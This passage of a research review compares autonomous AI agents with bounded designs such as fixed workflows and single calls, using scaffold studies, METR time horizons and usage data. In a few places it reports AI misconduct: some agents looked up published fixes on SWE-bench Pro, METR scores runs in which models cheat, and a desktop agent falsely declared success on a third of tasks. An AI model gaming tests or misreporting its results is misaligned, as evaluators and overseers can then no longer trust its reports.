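Three other problems affect the 28-point figure. The study ran every model with reasoning switched off, contrary to the registered plan, and a model that cannot reason at length may gain more from a separate planning step. The ReAct loop also had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Finally, only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. All the lost runs were on Claude models, and most used the two scaffolds that plan. Counting the lost runs as failures halves the Opus gap to 14 points. Excluding them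 could also bias the result, because the error tended to occur after the software had trimmed older web addresses from a long context, so the lost runs may have been on harder questions.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them avoids the tool problem. On the harder questions, with lost runs dropped, Haiku did 26 points better with a planner, actor and rater than with a planner and executor. The difference was about 4 points for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. In this comparison, the stronger Claude models did depend less on their scaffold, as the author had predicted. The pattern does not extend to the other companies' models. Gemini and GPT-5.5 did better with the planner and executor, by 11 and 4 points respectively.

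The results also suggest that coordinating several roles helps less when a single agent is already good. Gemini scored 69% on the harder questions in the ReAct loop and gained 6 points from a planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 scored 76% and gained 2 points. The Claude models started at 31% to 56% and gained 19 to 28 points. The comparison covers only five models, with unequal tools, but it fits Fu and colleagues' earlier finding that most multi-agent systems did worse than one ordinary agent on GPT-4.1.

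None of the three scaffolds is a bounded design, because in each the model chooses its own tool calls and acts without approval. The ReAct loop gives the model the most freedom, but this did not help on the harder questions. Averaged over the five models, the loop made 22 tool calls per attempt, against 6 for the planner and executor. After a tool error, it reached a correct answer in 38% of attempts, against 51% for the planner and executor and 57% for the planner, actor and rater. Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained the most from the added structure. If stronger models made better use of freedom, as the widening prediction requires, Opus should have gained the least.

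### Why a ladder of very small models gave no direction

Wang and Huang compared five ready-made agent scaffolds on four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, all of which can run on a cheap graphics card. The 18 tasks asked for files such as a literature map or a cleaned data set, and a program scored them from 0 to 1. Mingbird, their own scaffold, had the highest average score at every model size, but they also wrote the tasks and the scoring program.

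They then asked whether its advantage grew or shrank with model size and calculated the answer in four ways:

| Model size | Best minus worst of five scaffolds | The same without mini-swe-agent | Mingbird minus goose | Mingbird minus its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 1.9B | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3.7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| 4.7B | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
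| Change per tenfold increase in size | +0.20 | +0.01 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

The first column suggests that scaffolds matter more as models grow, and the last suggests that Mingbird's advantage is disappearing. Only the trend in the last column has a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the best rival in that comparison changes from Goose at 0.75B to pi at every larger size. The average for pi rose from 0.17 to 0.89 from the smallest model to the largest.

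Wang and Huang trace the apparent trends to three features of the experiment. Mini-swe-agent accepts replies only in one strict format, which the small Qwen models rarely produced, so its score stayed near zero while the other scaffolds improved, which widened the spread. At 4.7B, Mingbird and goose both had perfect scores on 8 of the 18 tasks, which narrowed Mingbird's lead. The 3.7B model is a Granite model from IBM, while the other three are Qwen models. Mini-swe-agent did better with it and OpenCode scored zero, which creates a peak in the middle of the size range.

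To find out whether stronger base models widen or narrow the gap, they argue, a study needs rival scaffolds that all work with the smallest model, tasks on which even the largest model falls short of the maximum score, and either at least two model families at every size or a range of sizes within one family. It would also need repeated runs, since Mingbird at 0.75B averaged 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 on three occasions with nothing changed.

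Wang and Huang also varied model strength by compressing the 3.7B Granite model, storing its weights at 3.15, 3.63, 4.85 and 6.50 bits each. They expected Mingbird's lead over pi to grow as compression damaged the model. The lead was 0.03, 0.26, 0.33 and 0.29 in that order, so it almost disappeared at the heaviest compression. Much of the lead at the two higher settings came from pi running out of time. When Wang and Huang gave credit for files that already existed at the deadline, the lead became 0.00, 0.26, 0.02 and 0.00. The two predictions together imply this rise and fall. The badly damaged model could do almost nothing in either scaffold, the barely damaged one worked about equally well in both, and the choice of scaffold mattered only in between.

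Their records also show how a scaffold helps a weak model. On one task at 0.75B, the model running in pi sent the same failing command to list a folder 273 times, until the error messages filled its context. The same model completed the task in Mingbird, which blocks repeated calls and clears out the context. When Wang and Huang switched off only the rule that blocks repeats, Mingbird's average fell by 0.41, and 8 of the 18 tasks that had produced files no longer produced any. Single runs at this size vary by almost that much, so the number is rough, but the loss of files always went in the same direction. The weak model did better when this rule limited what the agent could do.

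### Repository work and frontier models

The closest larger-scale evidence on direction comes from Hu and colleagues (2026), who ran ten models in both mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, according to Wang and Huang. As the models became more capable, the gain from the scaffold shrank on issue-repair benchmarks but grew on open-ended work in a code repository. Wang and Huang give only the directions, so the trends may be small. Still, the split fits the ceiling explanation, because strong models already fix most self-contained bugs in a simple scaffold and have more to gain on open-ended repository work.

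Comparisons across studies of SWE-bench Verified also seem to show the gap narrowing. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of problems with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62% with much more. Letting mini-SWE-agent write its own tools added only about 3 points with Gemini 3 Pro. The drop from 29 points to 3 is weak evidence, because the two comparisons used different scaffolds and mini-SWE-agent was already a good one. Verified's faulty tests also keep honest scores well below 100%, so two good scaffolds on a strong model will tend to get similar scores.

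A large scaffold effect can still appear on a frontier model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, tested the model on interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. This 37-point gap is larger than any in the GAIA study, which tested much weaker models. Stronger models can only narrow the gap on this benchmark, because the score in the better scaffold is already near the maximum.

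### Autonomy against scaffold quality

The GAIA study, the five-scaffold ladder, the ten-model comparison and the ARC-AGI-3 result all compare one agent scaffold with another. They show how much of a model's ability a scaffold can waste, and how that amount changes with the model, but not how much performance a firm would lose by using a bounded design. Even if the gap between two agent scaffolds shrinks, the gap between both of them and a fixed workflow could grow.

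García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment varies autonomy only by comparing an agent with a single call, and mostly uses models that are small by current standards. The best available evidence on the gap between a fixed workflow and an agent is still the software repair results in an earlier section. There the pipeline clearly beat SWE-agent with GPT-4o, but its lead almost vanished with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent was well ahead with o3-mini. These results suggest that the gap moves in the agent's favour as models improve, whereas on the data-engineering tasks the gap between the agent and the single call moved in the single call's favour.

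Both trends could be real. A single call catches up when the model no longer needs feedback, which happens first on short tasks. A fixed workflow already uses feedback, such as test results on its patches, so a better model may gain less from the workflow than from being able to change its plan. But the software repair trend is based on only three models, and OpenAI built its own scaffold for o3-mini, so a better agent scaffold may explain part of the shift. None of these studies ran the same fixed workflow and the same agent with several generations of one model family on tasks that the newest generation still often fails.

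## Reasoning models that search within a single call

Most of the scaffold comparisons so far excluded long reasoning. Wang and Huang turned it off in every run, and it was nominally off in the GAIA study too. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, can do some of a scaffold's work within one response.

Given the date bug, such a model might guess that the function assumes a time zone and trace the code line by line. It might then notice that a helper function returns an empty value, drop the guess and draft a different patch. A ReAct loop or a retry workflow also proposes, checks and backtracks, but does so over several calls, with software storing the results between them.

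Everything in that chain of thought comes from the prompt and the model's training. The model has no tools, so it can't run the tests or check whether an edit worked. If the crash depends on which version of a library the user installed, longer reasoning yields more guesses about the version but can't confirm any of them. Reasoning within a single call can therefore reproduce the part of an agent's advantage that comes from searching, but not the part that comes from observing its environment.

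### What a loop can compute that one call cannot

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, isolate the searching part. Their example is a network of N points joined by one-way links, and the task is to decide whether any path leads from point s to point t. The points stand for states of a reasoning process and the links for valid steps. The model only has to answer whether one particular link exists. A scaffold does the rest:

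1. It marks s as visited and puts it on a list of points to explore.
2. For each point on the list, it asks the model which unvisited points it links to.
3. It marks those points as visited, and they become the new list.
4. When the list is empty, it answers yes if it has marked t.

This takes at most N² model calls and an amount of memory proportional to N.

A single call has to answer the whole question from the table of links. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers no matter how large the network of points is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in the class TC<sup>0</sup>, which have fixed depth and gates that can count their inputs, can compute anything a transformer can. The path question is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine allowed to guess can solve with very little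 memory. Most theorists believe that TC<sup>0</sup> does not contain all of NL, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer of reasonable size can answer every case of the path question in one pass.

A short chain of thought does not help. If the input has length n and the chain has about c·log<sub>2</sub> n tokens, each from an alphabet Σ, the number of possible chains is

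|Σ|<sup>c·log<sub>2</sub> n</sup> = n<sup>c·log<sub>2</sub> |Σ|</sup>

The number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so a circuit can check them all in parallel with only two extra layers and stay in TC<sup>0</sup>.

The theorem is only weak evidence against reasoning models, however. With 1,000 points the table has a million entries, so a chain with c = 1 has 20 tokens, and doubling the number of points adds only two more. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens and can write more on larger problems. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, the number of possible chains grows exponentially and the proof no longer works. The theorem is not evidence for autonomy either, because the scaffold in the example is a fixed workflow in which ordinary code does all the searching and the model only looks up entries in a table.

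### Closing the difference

Gai and colleagues then trained very small transformers to reproduce a scaffold's search in a single response. Models the same size as the one inside the scaffold fell short, and more training data did not fix this. Three changes narrowed the gap:

- **A larger model.** On small box-pushing puzzles, the largest models overtook one search scaffold. With another, the gap fell from 65 points to 13 but did not close.
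- **A simpler scaffold.** When the scaffold only deleted the last four tokens after an error and tried again, a same-sized model reached about 97% on familiar bracket sequences, against 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect checker. On an unfamiliar mix it reached 68%, against 87%.
- **A longer chain of thought.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model that wrote out only a few steps did far worse than the same model in a scaffold. At 19 or 20 steps it matched the scaffold.

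The arithmetic scaffold's checker had access to the correct next step, so part of the scaffold's lead at short lengths came from information that the single call lacked.

The pattern also appears in ordinary language models. Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning off, on competition mathematics. The model solved about 31% of the problems in one response and 43.6% in a scaffold that used 85 calls to sample many solutions and merge them in stages. After training on the scaffold's transcripts, the model solved about 36% in one response. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way beat the scaffold.

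QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to write proofs, was harder to improve. On 300 problems of medium difficulty, scaffolds of five to seven calls gave no clear gain over one call. A 40-call scaffold did give a clear gain, but its full transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once. Its developers' own scaffold raises its score on a set of olympiad proofs from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens, or roughly 15 times as many per solved problem. An outside loop can still help a reasoning model, but few buyers would pay for that many tokens for routine work.

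### One long call against several short ones

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one long call with several multi-call pipelines given the same total budget of thinking tokens, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. The pipelines split a question into steps, ran debates or picked among independent answers. Answering each test question required several linked facts.

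Tran and Kiela report that the single call was the best design, or statistically tied with the best, at every token budget above the smallest. The smallest budget was 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, and there the single call averaged 29.0% and a step-by-step pipeline 36.4%. At 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% and the pipeline 37.6%.

They explain this with a result from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single call has in view, and M is the messages that pass between calls, then M is computed from C and

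I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The inequality assumes that the model uses its whole context well, and Tran and Kiela expect pipelines to catch up when the context is long or noisy. It also does not apply to an agent that runs a test, because the test result O is not computed from C. The agent then works from C and O together, and I(Y; C, O) is at least as large as I(Y; C). Kimi-Dev's gain of about 7.5 points from testing and revising its patches shows that the difference can matter.

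Simhadri's experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash show a similar contrast. He added a call that reviewed the finished transcript of a ReAct run and could correct the answer without using any tools. On grade-school maths, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% and used 28% more tokens. On HotpotQA, it used 35% more tokens and raised accuracy from 38.3% to 39.2%, a gain within the noise. The maths transcripts already contained everything needed for the answer, but the HotpotQA transcripts may often have lacked the right passage.

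### Whole repositories in the prompt

*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) put the whole code repository in the prompt, so no agent had to search for the file containing a bug. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts two million tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts one million. Removing comments, tests and files in other languages made 85% of the SWE-bench Verified problems fit within the two-million-token limit. For the rest, the model ranked files by name and the software included as many as would fit. The prompt included instructions to restate the relevant code and reason step by step before writing a patch.

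The full system is a short fixed workflow that samples eight patches and uses tests and a vote to choose one. Without that selection, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of a 100-problem subset and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%. The table compares the full system with Agentless and CodeAct, an open-source agent. In the Claude row, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked six files and Claude wrote the patches.

| Base model | Repository in prompt | Agentless | CodeAct agent |
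|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% | 45.2% | 58.0% |
| Average cost per problem | $2.60 | $0.25 | $0.87 |

If the average costs hold for the Gemini 1.5 Pro runs, each solved problem cost about $6.84 with the repository in the prompt, $0.78 with Agentless and $4.63 with the agent. Jiang and colleagues estimate that storing the processed repository between queries would cut their $2.60 cost to about $0.73, but the code changes slightly from one bug to the next, which makes reuse harder.

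The architectural cost therefore ranges from −19 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 9 points on Claude. The agent did poorly on Gemini partly because its scaffold did not suit the model. Agentless, which was built for other models, solved only 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro until Jiang and colleagues fixed how it handled the model's output, and they made no such fix to CodeAct. The agent also had only one attempt, while the non-agentic system had eight candidate patches.

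The instruction to reason step by step mattered more than any other feature Jiang and colleagues removed. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 9% of the 100 problems instead of 32%. Removing the instruction to restate the code lowered the score by only four points.

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, solved 31 of 100 Verified problems in mini-SWE-agent. It solved none in a single call with 64,000 tokens of code, although the prompt always included the files that needed changing. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% in a single call, with no agent run for comparison. The agents' sessions mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so they did not need to handle long texts.

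Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. Jiang and colleagues avoided line numbers by having the model quote the old code and write its replacement, which ordinary code can then apply. The 31-point gap probably reflects both a real weakness on long inputs and a fragile output format, and it comes from one attempt by a small model. I would not use it as an estimate for a well-built single call.

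Models struggle to search long inputs with little or no reasoning. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests whether models can find a particular sequence of words in a long text. Every model lost a lot of accuracy at low or no reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 improved steadily as its token budget grew, but its scores on the harder variants stayed below its score on the basic task. When a model got the answer wrong, even the first word was wrong, so it had failed to find the sequence rather than miscopied it.

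### Reasoning switched on and off

Long reasoning also makes a model a better agent. *SHERLOC* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length and one not, in the same scaffold for locating bugs. The reasoning version found 74.0% of the relevant locations on SWE-bench Verified, and the other found 10.2%. The non-reasoning version failed to produce a valid answer in 87% of its attempts. The two versions had different training, so the 64-point gap isn't purely the effect of thinking before each step.

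*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, found that adding software tools to the usual mouse-and-screenshot control helped a reasoning model and hurt a non-reasoning one. The non-reasoning model wrongly declared success on 33.0% of the 309 tasks, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning model. A firm that used a non-reasoning model to measure the performance gap between agentic and non-agentic systems could conclude that an agent's tools are worthless.

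Reasoning and scaffolding work better together than either does alone on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that a plain call solved 15.5% of the puzzles, a call with step-by-step reasoning 30.0%, and a multi-role scaffold that ran code to check its rules 57.5%. Removing the scaffold's space for private reasoning lowered its score to 51.75% and its cost by 32%, making each solved puzzle about 24% cheaper. The scaffold's ability to test its rules on the examples probably explains much of its lead over the reasoning call. García-Carrasco and colleagues likewise found that extra tokens did not explain their models' gains from a workspace.

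The effect on waiting time depends on where the reasoning happens. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model directs helper agents that use tools:

| Configuration | Average seconds per query |
|---|---|
| No tools, no reasoning | 2.3 |
| Helpers with tools, no reasoning | 7.9 |
| Only the directing model reasons | 8.5 |
| Only the helpers reason | 14.0 |
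| Both reason | 10.6 |

When the directing model reasoned, it used roughly half as many turns and tool calls, which offset most of the time it spent reasoning. Reasoning cut the wait from 11.2 to 5.1 seconds on a set of very hard exam questions, but raised it from 9.5 to 14.9 seconds on GAIA.

### When the provider runs the tools

All of these comparisons assume that the experimenter knows what happens inside a call, which is often untrue of commercial models. Reasoning settings are imprecise. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting on Gemini 3 Flash Preview still lets the model reason a little, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does not offer that setting. The GAIA study included Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so reasoning was probably not fully off for that model. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini 2.5 showed far less thinking in a single call than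 the budget they had requested, and more in several calls under the same budget. On one of their question sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% in a single call at 500 tokens and 66.0% in the step-by-step pipeline, but the pipeline's lead may only reflect more thinking.

Tools inside the call are a bigger problem, because a provider can run the whole agent loop on its own servers while the developer sends one request and gets one response. Jiang and colleagues had to disable Google search in Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat it as a model that only reads a prompt. With search on, the model could have looked up the published fix during the call, as some agents did on SWE-bench Pro.

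A call that searches or runs code is an agent by the definitions used here, even though the developer's own code contains no loop. Comparing it with an ordinary agent understates the cost of giving up the loop. For safety, the number of requests matters less than what the call is able to change:

| What the provider lets the call do | What the model can learn | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|
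| Write text only | Nothing beyond the prompt | None until someone uses the answer |
| Search the web | Current facts, perhaps the published fix | Search queries can carry private text to outside sites |
| Run code in a sealed, disposable machine | Whether a patch passes the tests | None outside the machine, if the seal holds |
| Write to the user's files or accounts | The results of real actions | Whatever damage that access allows |

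For the date bug, a call with a sealed machine could try ten patches, read the test results and return one patch for a person to review. It would choose its own steps, like an autonomous agent, but like the plain single call, it could not alter the library. A firm that worries mainly about damage could accept this design, and a rule that banned loops would give up its performance for little extra safety. None of the experiments above measured how much of an agent's performance advantage such a call would recover. A researcher could measure this by running the same model with text only, with a sealed machine and with full access, and logging every tool call the provider makes.

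## Task length and the value of autonomy

A skilled programmer might fix the date bug in ten minutes but need forty hours to replace the library's whole date-handling module. The benefits and risks of letting a model work alone both grow with the length of the task, so a firm that loses almost nothing by using a bounded design on the bug could lose a great deal by using one on the module.

### Handovers and compounding errors

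With single calls, a person has to gather the files, write the prompt, read the patch and apply it. Suppose this handover takes five minutes and one call does ten minutes of a programmer's work. The bug then needs one handover, while the module needs 240, which take 20 hours. An autonomous agent needs only one handover at the end of either job. Even if reviewing the finished module takes two hours, the agent saves the person 18 hours on the module and nothing on the bug.

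Handovers probably also get harder as a job goes on, since the person has to remember the decisions from earlier calls and pass them to the next one. A fixed workflow avoids the handovers, but its developer has to foresee the steps of a forty-hour job that the firm may do only once.

Accumulating errors are a reason to prefer the bounded design. If an agent takes 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. An early mistake usually does more harm than a late one, because later work builds on it. According to the Russian news report *Назван главный риск при поручении длинных задач ИИ-агентам* (Вести.ru, 2026), Git in Sky founder Sergei Zhitinsky gives this reason for splitting long tasks into checked stages. He would let an agent work at length on analysis and planning, but have a person review its work before it changes anything.

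Agents catch some of their own mistakes, as Kimi-Dev did when it revised its first patches. If the agent in the example noticed and fixed four out of five errors, it would finish all 100 steps correctly 82% of the time instead of 37%. The case for autonomy on long tasks therefore depends heavily on how fast success falls with length in practice.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of this. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% version. The method has four steps:

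1. METR collects software tasks that a program can score. The first suite combined 66 new short tasks with two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench.
2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length.
3. An agent attempts each task about eight times. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models ran in METR's own agent scaffold.
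4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4<sup>−1/β</sup>, which is always shorter. In the first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% ones.

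The hours in a time horizon are the time a task takes a human. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish such a task much sooner, and the figure does not mean it can run for 16 hours without going wrong. The horizon is measured with the model running in an agent scaffold, so it describes only the autonomous side of the comparison with bounded designs.

### Current values and the 16-hour limit

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR then tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

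The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

METR's tasks limit the time horizons it can measure. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and strong models now solve some of the hardest in the suite. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less and that its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, is nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the few very long tasks are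 more often guessed than measured.

The analyst's choices matter more in these conditions. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Horizons also depend on how METR scores runs in which the model cheats.

METR updated its method on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results and say capabilities are getting harder to measure. The suite now includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than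 people did. An agent may therefore be able to work alone for many hours when a program can check the result, but still need a person for a much shorter job that calls for judgement.

### Doubts about the curve

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but at other lengths it rose almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding matters less for tasks of 2 to 8 hours, which are longer than the range where difficulty hardly rose.

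The human times are a larger source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. A firm can therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon estimate.

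METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. A real forty-hour job usually has vaguer goals and more ways to cause damage, so an unattended agent would probably do worse on it than the curve implies. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

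### An eight-hour task in four stages

The reported horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, though subject to those doubts, can illustrate what a bounded design gains and loses on a long task. They are 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, which gives β ≈ 0.84. The formula then implies a success rate of about 64% on an 8-hour task and 85% on a 2-hour one.

A firm could leave the agent alone for the whole 8 hours, or split the work into four 2-hour stages and have a person check each one before the next begins. If each stage fails 15% of the time, an average of 0.6 stages (4 × 0.15) would need repair. If nobody checked, all four stages would succeed about 52% of the time (0.85<sup>4</sup>).

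The table repeats the calculation with other plausible horizons. The 32-hour case allows for a true 50% horizon above 16 hours. The 4-hour case uses the 80% horizon that Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for the same model. The last row divides both horizons by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3.

| Horizons at 50% and 80% | 8-hour task succeeds | 2-hour stage succeeds | Stages needing repair | All four succeed unchecked |
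|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 h and 3 h 6 min | 64% | 85% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 32 h and 3 h 6 min | 69% | 84% | 0.6 | 49% |
| 16 h and 4 h | 67% | 89% | 0.4 | 62% |
| 7 h and 1 h 21 min | 47% | 74% | 1.0 | 30% |

Suppose that a person redoes by hand whatever the agent gets wrong, and that every check finds every error. Without stages, the person redoes an 8-hour task 36% of the time, or about 2.9 hours on average. With stages, the person redoes an average of 0.6 two-hour stages, or about 1.2 hours. The stages reduce rework by about 1.7 hours but need three extra checks, so they save time overall if each extra check takes less than about 34 minutes. Measuring how long a check takes requires experiments with people, which the next section covers.

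This assumes that the stages behave like separate 2-hour tasks. A METR task comes with clear instructions and a clean starting point, whereas the third stage of a real project depends on decisions made in the first two. Somebody also has to find sensible places to divide the work. If the pieces fit together badly, the whole project can fail even when every stage passes its check.

The 53% also depends on the assumption that success in one stage doesn't make success in the next more likely. METR's curve gives 64% for a single 8-hour task, which conflicts with that assumption. One explanation is that an agent able to do the first quarter of a project can usually do the rest, much as runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Another is that the agent finds and fixes its earlier mistakes. The 0.6 repairs don't depend on the assumption, because the average number of failed stages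 is the sum of the four failure rates even if the failures cluster.

### Task length in real work

Agents show a similar pattern, with lower success rates, on OpenAI's own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

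These figures allow a rough test of how errors compound. If a six-hour task were two independent three-hour tasks, agents would have completed 0.23², or 5%, of the longer tasks in March and 0.46², or 21%, in October. They completed 13% and 35%, so errors seem to accumulate more slowly than independent stages would imply. But the mix of work may account for some of the difference, since agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

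The October rates also weaken the case for stages. If they applied to the 8-hour example, about two of the four stages would need repair, and an extra check would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 18 minutes. This estimate probably understates the benefit of stages, because both groups of tasks are wide, and a 2-hour stage is at the easy end of its group while an 8-hour task is at the hard end of its own.

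Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is more than ten times either. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A three-hour METR task could then take someone who already knows the code 18 minutes. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Naam finds that forecasts based on METR's horizons exceed the real-work ones by 33 to 41 times.

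### Chat and single exchanges in Anthropic's data

Anthropic's usage data allows a rare comparison between two bounded designs at different task lengths. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million records from the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether the attempt had succeeded.

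| | API records | Claude.ai chats |
|---|---|---|
| What each record contains | One prompt and one response | A whole conversation |
| Average task length for a person alone | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Average time for a person working with Claude | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Tasks rated successful | 49% | 67% |

Success falls as tasks get longer, so each kind of use has a task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. Chats succeed two-thirds of the time on longer tasks than those on which single exchanges succeed about half the time, which suggests that the 50% length is much longer for chats. Appel and colleagues suggest that this is because people in a chat can clarify, correct the model's course and try again. That fits the handover argument, since a person who steers every turn breaks a long task into short ones.

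The comparison is weak evidence about design. Claude rated its own work, and nobody ran a hidden test. The researchers checked the chat ratings against a person's on a small set of transcripts, and the API ratings against internal and synthetic data. They claim only that the ratings point in the right direction. A chat often shows whether the user was satisfied, while an API record ends with the model's response, so the two sets of ratings probably have different errors.

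Users also choose their own tasks. People may bring a three-hour task to a chat because they expect it to work, and developers send the API more computing work (52% of records against 36% of chats). This difference does not obviously explain the gap, because software development tasks in chats averaged 3.3 hours and still succeeded 61% of the time, well above the API's overall 49%. The mix also keeps changing, as Anthropic (2026) found in the next edition that coding was still moving from the chat service to automated workflows on the API.

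Some of the API records also come from the middle of longer sessions, so a record may hold one step of an agent's loop. A response that only opens a file could count as a failure even if the agent later fixed the bug. The 49% may therefore understate the success rate of a single call with a well-written prompt, and it does not measure any agent's success on a complete task.

### The missing curve for a bounded design

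Nobody appears to have published a time-horizon curve for a bounded design on the same tasks and base model as an agent. Such a curve would show how the performance gap between the two designs changes with task length. Suppose a fixed workflow running on Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours, the agent had one of 16 hours, and both had the same β. The 4-hour figure is invented, and the 40-hour row extends the curve far beyond the task lengths for which METR trusts it.

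| Task length | Agent | Fixed workflow (hypothetical) | Architectural cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 94% | 4 |
| 2 hours | 85% | 64% | 21 |
| 8 hours | 64% | 36% | 28 |
| 40 hours | 32% | 13% | 19 |

In this example, a benchmark of ten-minute tasks would show almost no performance cost and a benchmark of eight-hour tasks would show a very large one, though neither design has changed. The cost in points shrinks again on the longest tasks because both designs mostly fail. The ratio between their horizons is fourfold regardless of task length. That is two doublings, or a lag of about eight months if horizons double every four months.

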